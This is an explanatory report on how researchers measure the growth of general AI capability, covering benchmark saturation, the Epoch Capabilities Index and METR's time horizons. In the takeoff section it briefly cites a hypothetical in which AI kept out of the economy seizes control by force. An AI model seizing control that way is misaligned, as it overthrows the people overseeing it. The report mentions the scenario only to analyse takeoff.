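# Modelling the Growth of General AI Capability Across a Widening Set of Tasks

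## What growth in general AI capability means when the tasks keep changing

General capability is how well an AI system performs across a broad range of tasks. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it, and how fast it is improving, from test scores. This has become harder because the best systems now master many tests within a year or two of publication. Researchers keep writing harder ones, so most of the tests behind any long record of progress did not exist when the record began. Anyone judging whether AI progress is steady, speeding up or about to accelerate out of control has to rely on scores from a changing set of tests.

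### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed, scored collection of test tasks for AI systems. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that GPT-3 answered about 44% of them correctly in 2020 and that several leading models answered more than 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. A task set is the collection of tasks on which researchers measure performance, whether one benchmark or dozens, and it widens when they add harder or different tasks.

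Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25%, so a score near 25% carries almost no information about ability. The ceiling can be below 100% because some questions are faulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, makes both points. Epoch has found faults in its own tests. The changelog for its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a set of very hard mathematics problems, mentions a misprinted sample problem that several models had solved correctly.

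Benchmark scores rise with capability in the middle of a test's range but barely change near the bottom or top. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. At the top of the range, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score very highly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

The FrontierMath series includes one test that became too easy to separate the best AIs and another that is still too hard for most of them. The best system scored about 5% on Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every AI, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath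 Erdős* describes a newer benchmark of 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other AIs scored 0%. Those four may differ a good deal in mathematical ability, but this test can't measure the difference.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index approaches 1 as the top scores bunch together. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On a 400-question benchmark with a top score of 95% and a fifth-best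 of 93%, the index is about 0.93. If the fifth-best score were 80%, it would be about 0.11.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high saturation, defined as a score of 0.7 or more. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, though the age trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test questions were not visibly less saturated, but only four of the 60 had them.

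The count of 29 is sensitive to how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how the number of questions enters the formula, more than three quarters of the benchmarks moved to a different saturation category, although their ranking stayed much the same. The index also measures only how closely systems' scores bunch together, and they can bunch at the bottom. The five FrontierMath Erdős scores produce an index of about 0.78, "high saturation", on a test that almost no system can pass. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this, and reserve the term "stagnation" for cases where the top systems are indistinguishable but score far below the ceiling. They add that saturation can be good news, because bunching at the top of a valid test of some skill may simply mean that AI has acquired the skill.

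A saturated benchmark no longer measures progress. Adding harder tests and averaging all the scores doesn't solve this, because the average can fall even as systems improve. Suppose this year's best system scores 80% on test A and 60% on test B, an average of 70%. Next year's system scores 95% and 85%, and researchers add a hard test C, on which it scores 15%. Its average is 65%, although it beat the old system on both tests they share. Comparing the systems only on A and B correctly shows improvement, from 70% to 90%, but A is nearly saturated, and B will be too in another year.

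METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had to deal with changing tasks in its best-known measure, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the original tasks took human contractors 8 hours or less. By March, the leading system's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed this wide interval to near-saturation of the task set. METR's next revision, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable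 Tasks* (2026).

### Which tasks, what weights, what scale

Anyone who combines results on many tasks into one measure of capability has to choose the tasks, weight them, and put the result on a scale. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general form as I(t) = A(P₁(t), P₂(t), …), where P₁, P₂ and so on are performance on each task at time t, and A is the rule for combining them. The framework requires that the result never fall when performance on some task rises, but an enormous number of rules meet that requirement.

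*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares three starting points for choosing tasks. The first is psychologists' theories of human cognition, which supply ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning. That number is manageable, but a list drawn from human minds may leave out skills that only machines have. The second is lists of practical skills, which mean more to users but are either long (one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries) or need arbitrary pruning. The third is records of what people use AI for, which are closest to AI's effects on the world but always out of date.

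A measure of general AI capability also depends on how it weights tasks. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models the path to AI that can do every cognitive task, weights each task by its share of all earnings in 2020. This gives "AI can perform 30% of cognitive tasks" a definite meaning, but it gives no weight to work that nobody was paid for in 2020. Morris and colleagues object to economic weights because the value of a task changes with time and place, and AI itself will change it. Fixing the weights at one year keeps the measure stable, but they may stop reflecting the economy as AI changes it.

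The scale is the least visible choice. A rise from 50% to 59% correct and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first removes 18% of the mistakes and the second removes 90%. Jafari and colleagues prefer a logarithmic scale of error, on which a gain of 1 means dividing the average excess error by about 2.7. Ho and colleagues, who fit a single capability score to many benchmarks at once, set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, purely by convention. Researchers dispute whether equal steps on any such scale represent equal steps in ability, and the answer affects every claim that progress has sped up.

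### Takeoff: speed, continuity and impact

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Arguments about it often go wrong because people use "fast" and "slow" to mean several different things.

In the ordinary sense, a takeoff's speed is how long it takes. Davidson would call a takeoff of a month fast and one of fifty years slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines "slow takeoff" more technically, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By the figures Davidson uses, world output currently doubles about every 19 years, so even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

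Continuity is about whether capability climbs smoothly or jumps. The textbook of CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, stresses that continuity is separate from speed. A capability that doubles every week grows without jumps, yet after a year it is more than four quadrillion times its starting level. Growth can also be discontinuous but slow overall, as when a capability stays flat for thirty years, jumps once, and stays flat for another thirty.

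The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would be faster in calendar time, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout rather than only near the end. Similarly, in Davidson's framework, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a later arrival, because earlier systems helped less. A smoother takeoff may therefore bring powerful AI sooner while still leaving more years between the early warnings and the end of the takeoff.

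The word "continuous" is also ambiguous. In mathematics, an unbroken curve is continuous however sharply it bends. Forecasters usually call growth continuous if the earlier trend would have predicted it, and they call a jump far above that trend a discontinuity. How often systems are tested also matters, because a steep but smooth climb between two yearly tests looks the same as a jump.

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, the speed at which AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, the time AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For economic impact, he defines "significant" as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output and "transformative" as raising the growth rate roughly tenfold. Regulation could delay the use of very capable systems for decades, making impact takeoff slow even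 if capability takeoff is fast. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two if more advanced systems take less time to adopt. His extreme case is AI that regulators keep out of the economy altogether until it seizes control by force.

The gap makes economic output a poor measure of capability. In Davidson's own growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because cognitive labour cannot replace physical inputs. Sarma and colleagues add deployment as a stage between capability and impact, and point out that American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect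 on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### The shapes growth can take

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. S-shaped growth speeds up and then levels off towards a limit. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year. Super-exponential growth multiplies by a factor that keeps rising, so it eventually overtakes every exponential. The extreme case is singular growth, which in the mathematical model exceeds every finite level before some fixed date. The curves below all start at 1.

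| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 a year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| S-shaped: limit of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Exponential: doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Super-exponential: yearly factor itself doubles | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 2.1 million |
| Singular: passes every level before year 5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | no value |

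Early data are a poor guide to which curve capability is following. At year 2 the S-shaped and exponential paths differ by 0.4, which is less than the error in many measurements of AI capability. The singular path is the lowest in the table for three years and matches the linear path at year 4, then reaches 50 at year 4.9 and 500 at year 4.99.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale. Exponential growth becomes a straight line when its logarithm is plotted, and Ho and colleagues' capability scores do rise in roughly a straight line while the corresponding time horizons grow exponentially. Jafari and colleagues define singular growth as capability going to infinity in finite time, but this cannot happen on their own benchmark-based scale as long as errors stay above the irreducible minimum it assumes. Error on a fixed set of tasks can only fall so far, which limits how high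 the score can rise. Measured capability can grow without limit only if the set of tasks keeps widening or the measure is based on something other than test results.

### Uneven progress and the single number

A curve of this kind tracks one number, but AI systems perform very unevenly across tasks. Morris and colleagues call this unevenness jaggedness and measure it against people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on a test of visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 above on mathematics and 0.47 above on visual reasoning. The average of the two scores rises from 0.49 to 1.38, mostly because visual reasoning improved.

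Two tasks are far too few to judge either system, but they show how much an average depends on its weights, which are chosen before any test is run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.49 comes from equal weights. With nine tenths of the weight on mathematics, it would score about 1.7 above the human baseline, and with nine tenths on visual reasoning it would score 0.7 below, so the weights determine whether it counts as better or worse than people.

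The unevenness comes partly from how companies train their systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR's November results offer some support for this. AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

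Most benchmarks, like training, consist of checkable tasks because someone has to mark the results. A capability score built from these tasks may therefore rise faster than ability at work that is hard to mark, such as deciding which research question to pursue. When researchers add such work to the task set, the measured pace of progress can drop even if systems are improving as quickly as before.

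## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to track general capability across a changing set of benchmarks. It places every AI system on one scale, so researchers can compare a chatbot from 2023 with an agent from 2026 even though hardly any test is informative about both. The method comes from the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

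The statistical method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students sit both an easy exam and a hard one, their results show how much harder the hard one is. Examiners can then put everyone else's marks on the same scale.

### The equation

The index rests on one equation for the score that a system should get on a benchmark:

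score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, also called its discrimination. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a system should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above. Each further unit adds less, because the score can't pass 100%.

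The slope depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a system that can answer one can answer most of the others, so scores rise quickly over a narrow range of capability. If the questions range from easy to hard, scores rise gradually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. The capability gain needed to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark is 2.77 divided by its slope, which is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two closely matched systems near its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

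The equation does not include a system's release date, its developer or the computing power that went into it, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend comes from the scores.

### Linking systems that never took the same test

Suppose three tests, A, B and C, have difficulties of 0, 3 and 6, each with a slope of 1. Each year's best system is two units more capable than the last, and researchers run it only on the tests current that year.

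| System | True capability | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 73% | – | – | 73% |
| Year 2 | 3 | 95% | 50% | – | 73% |
| Year 3 | 5 | – | 88% | 27% | 57% |

The average scores stall and then fall, even though capability rises by two units each year. Converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), recovers these gains because it undoes σ. With a slope of 1, the log-odds equal capability minus difficulty. On test A, the Year 1 system has log-odds of 1 and the Year 2 system has 3, so the Year 2 system is two units more capable, however hard A is. On test B, the Year 2 system has log-odds of 0 and the Year 3 system has 2, another gain of two units. The Year 1 and Year 3 systems have no test in common, but each shares one with the Year 2 system, so the gap between them must be four units.

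Links that run through a nearly saturated test are much weaker than others, because a handful of faulty questions can distort them. If the Year 2 system had scored 97% on test A instead of 95%, its estimated lead over Year 1 would have been about 2.5 units instead of 2. Two extra percentage points on test B, where it scored 50%, would have moved its position by less than 0.1 units.

The example also assumes that the slopes are known, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. If B's slope were 2, the Year 3 system's 88% would put it just one unit ahead of the Year 2 system, and progress would seem to have halved. To estimate a slope, researchers need scores from several systems at different capability levels. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or about five scores for each unknown.

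Real results form the same kind of staircase. These come from an early version of the index, for which Epoch AI published scores on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty:

| System | ECI | GSM8K (school word problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
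| o1-mini (high effort) | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4's 1% on the competition problems is weak evidence of how far it was behind o1-mini, since a far weaker system could also have scored 1%. The estimate of that gap depends on many other benchmarks and on systems whose capabilities fall between the two.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so someone has to choose both. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any difference C − D, so it doesn't change any predicted score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves every prediction the same.

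Ho and colleagues fix their scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI fixes the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two systems score 1.81 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points. Ratios of scores are meaningless on both scales, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so GPT-5's 15% higher ECI score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

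According to Epoch AI, a rise in ECI from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on the choice of σ. Equal steps in ECI are equal changes in the log-odds of success on any given benchmark, but treating them as equal steps in ability is a further assumption. Stretching the upper part of the scale and redrawing each benchmark's curve to match would fit the same scores equally well, but would make recent progress look faster.

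### What the 2025 paper found

Ho and colleagues took their scores from Epoch AI's own tests and from results that others had published, leaving out any system with three or fewer scores. The remaining scores filled about a fifth of the grid of 179 systems by 38 benchmarks. They then used a standard least-squares program, which runs in a few seconds, to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values.

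The resulting scores rank the systems roughly as their users would expect, with Claude 2.0 at 1.40, GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Among systems that set a record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is therefore about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 ECI points. This rate comes from a single straight line, but the pace may have changed, since the same data can also be fitted with a line that bends in April 2024.

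The difficulty estimates are less reliable, particularly for the newest benchmarks. Most scores on those are close to zero, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

METR's time horizons provide an outside check on the capability scores. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon was fitted to about 60% of the systems that had both, then tested on the rest. Its R² was 0.85, meaning it accounted for 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks generally did worse. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten systems.

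On the fitted line, one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by about 7.6 each year. The 0.85 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because newer systems tend to be better at almost everything, so any two reasonable measures of AI performance will rise together over time. The combined score also beats most single benchmarks, which is better evidence in its favour.

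Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. Within a family of systems built to the same recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. They used the slope of that relationship to work out how much of the frontier's progress extra compute could not explain. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. However, their slope came from just three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

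### The index in 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis put the leading system, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-4 at 126.2. The frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

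GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, above the trend for earlier reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to that week, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so the record was at the top of the expected range. One such result is weak evidence of a faster trend, and part of the gap may be due to a change Epoch AI made that autumn in how it calculates the index.

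The new method keeps the equation but replaces least squares with a Bayesian model. The program produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores, rather than one best value for each. A system's published ECI is its average over those sets, and the interval around it covers the middle 90%. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the switch: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and researchers can compare systems directly. They can estimate how likely one system is to be better than another by counting the sets in which it has the higher capability, which they couldn't do from two overlapping intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because the scale is defined by fixing them at 130 and 150.

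Each benchmark now also has its own noise level. The noise is greatest where the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards either end. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically differ from the expected score by 10 points when that score is 50%, they differ by about 4 points when it is 95%. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, so perfect scores on easy tests aren't enough.

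Perfect scores are another problem, because the beta distribution, which the new method uses for scores, can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore moves such scores to 0.1% and 99.9% first. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The sensitivity could arise because the beta distribution works with the logarithm of the distance from 100%, and by that measure 99.9% is much more extreme than 99%. Under least squares, it hardly matters which of the two values replaces a perfect score, because they are less than a point apart. As more systems get perfect scores on older tests, the arbitrary cut-off could start to affect the ranking.

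Existing scores can change too, because adding a new result means refitting the whole index. Grok 4 scored 145.9 in the early version of the index and 146.9 in September 2026. Anyone quoting an ECI score should therefore give its date.

### Is one number enough?

If capability were a single number, a system with a higher number would do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. A benchmark's slope affects the size of the lead but not which system leads. The single-number assumption is therefore easy to test, and strictly speaking it is false.

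GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 overall to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI calculates these domain scores by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating a system's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone.

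These figures can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every domain to rise at the pace of the general index. If all companies' systems improved faster at mathematics than at software year after year, the general fit could result in steeper slopes for the mathematics benchmarks, which would hide the difference in pace. A one-off jump in mathematics could still show up.

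Ho and colleagues had already seen specialisation in their residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reached a similar result from nearly the same data. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between systems, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left. The first component was close to the ECI. The second, which he called "Claudiness", corresponded to strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

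Adding people to the scale causes a more serious problem. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the reverse pattern. No single ranking of people and AI systems can produce both results. In 2026 researchers tried scoring each system and each group of people on four capabilities instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and the kind of question answering that older benchmarks tested. Each benchmark depends on the four in different proportions. The best AI systems scored above every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but below individual experts on abstract reasoning.

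This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did, but the available scores filled only 6% of the grid, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a series usually improve on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the groups of people somewhat differently. There is good evidence that AI performance has more than one dimension, but much less evidence about what the dimensions are.

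A related question is whether the general factor is getting weaker. Psychologists have argued about general factors since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In human tests, one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI systems, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Across the 19 systems with scores on all five, the main factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

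The share was 92% among systems released from March 2023 to March 2024, whose scores averaged 59%. It fell to 77% among those released from April to September 2024, whose scores averaged 80%. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised as they improve.

That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The two groups contain only eight and seven systems, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. Saturation could also produce the drop without any specialisation. Near the top of a test, real differences between systems' scores shrink faster than the noise. At 95%, a small gain in capability raises the score only a fifth as much as at 50%, while the noise in Epoch AI's model is still 44% as large. As average scores rise from 59% to 80%, noise should therefore account for a larger share of the variation, and any common factor for a smaller one.

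Krakauer also removed the main factor and measured the correlations that remained among the five benchmarks. They averaged −0.24. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it leaves residuals that sum to roughly zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25. The negative average is therefore little evidence of trade-offs between skills. It is more telling that some pairs stayed positively correlated, namely the harder mathematics and science tests, and coding and school arithmetic.

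The 90% figure is itself biased in the other direction, because it pools old and new systems, and new ones beat old ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the main factor's share fell to 77%, but every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. So systems that are unusually good for their date on one of these benchmarks tend to be unusually good on the others.

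Benchmark scores could share a common factor because of some general ability, but also because companies train on much the same text or prepare their systems for the same well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, prepare more for such tests. If so, the index overrates those models and understates how far they trail the leading proprietary systems.

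The main argument for keeping one number is that it predicts most scores fairly well. The R² of Ho and colleagues' predictions averaged 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 across those with more than 40. The model was fitted to these same results, so this is not a test on new data. Still, each prediction uses just one number for the system and two for the benchmark.

Differences between skills are also small next to the progress of the past few years. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores are 6 points apart, less than half a year's progress at the recent rate, while its overall score is about 40 points above GPT-4's. A single score can show growth that large, but it is a poor way to decide which of two rival systems is better when they are 2 points apart.

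### What counts as one benchmark

The index has another weakness that adding more dimensions wouldn't fix. Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because many publishers release only averages. As a result, the weight of a set of questions depends on how publishers group them into benchmarks.

Suppose a system has taken one coding benchmark and one mathematics benchmark, both with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. It scored 73% on coding, which corresponds to a capability of 4, and 27% on mathematics, which corresponds to 2. The least-squares estimate is 3, the capability at which the predicted score equals the average of the two scores, 50%. Splitting the coding benchmark into two equally hard halves, with a score of 73% on each, gives three scores to fit. Their average is 58%, so the estimated capability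 rises to 3.3, even though the system's answers are the same.

This problem can arise even if nobody splits a benchmark on purpose. Ten similar mathematics tests by different authors count for about ten times as much as one, while a skill that nobody has written a test for counts for nothing. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They suggest fitting the model to individual questions wherever publishers make the answers available, and letting users choose or reweight the benchmarks in the meantime. Question-level data would stop an arbitrary split from changing the result, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give coding relative to mathematics.

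## METR's time horizon: task difficulty measured in human working time

An ECI score is hard to interpret without knowing what other systems scored. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the working time of skilled people. A system's horizon is the length of task, measured in that unit, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The calculation doesn't include how long the system itself works, so a system with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in three minutes or take all night.

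### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours.

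METR first timed people who had about five years of relevant experience on average but no prior knowledge of the particular task. Kwa and colleagues recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. They used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

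AI agents then tried the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is an AI model plus software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scored every attempt. Where success was a matter of degree, as with the trading program's speed, Kwa and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it reached a threshold set to represent human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve for each system:

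P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's time horizon, α is the slope and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. However, Epoch AI infers difficulties from AI systems' scores, while METR bases them on human working time before any AI system tries the task.

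METR also weights the tasks, because many belong to families of close variants and a large family could otherwise dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts three times as much as a task with no variants, instead of nine times.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

Suppose a system completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of 2-hour tasks. The log-odds of those success rates are 1.2 and −0.6. Two hours is three doublings of 15 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling, which is α if the logarithms of task length are to base 2. The log-odds reach zero after two doublings, at one hour, which is the system's time horizon. METR's program fits all the tasks at once by searching for the h and α that best match the observed successes and failures.

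An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39. If the log-odds rise by 0.6 each time task length is halved, reaching that rate takes 2.3 halvings from an hour, so the same system has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its 95% horizon would be 2 minutes. If the curve were twice as steep, the 50% horizon could still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. One possible reason for the gap is that longer tasks offer more chances to fail, the idea behind *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent with a 50% horizon of an hour were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, a narrower gap than METR observed. Tasks of the same length also vary greatly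 in difficulty for AI, which widens the gap by making success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

The gap was especially wide for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR tested in late 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It may still have been more reliable than they were. METR explained in a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. A system that starts to succeed at very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones.

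METR's note describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. The evidence for the 50% horizon is stronger, but people who give work to an AI system usually want it to succeed more than half the time.

### Widening the task set

In the 2025 paper, horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. They had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The last few systems were above the trend, possibly because progress sped up from 2024 or because the measure combines separate suites of short and long tasks.

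Some of the improvement came from agents recovering better from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent running o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its failures, the GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, while the o1 agent did this in 2. Half of the o1 agent's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder.

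By the end of 2025, METR needed more long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new testing software, though this had less effect than the change of tasks. It then estimated some systems' horizons again:

| System | Horizon on 2025 tasks | Horizon in version 1.1 | Change |
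|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
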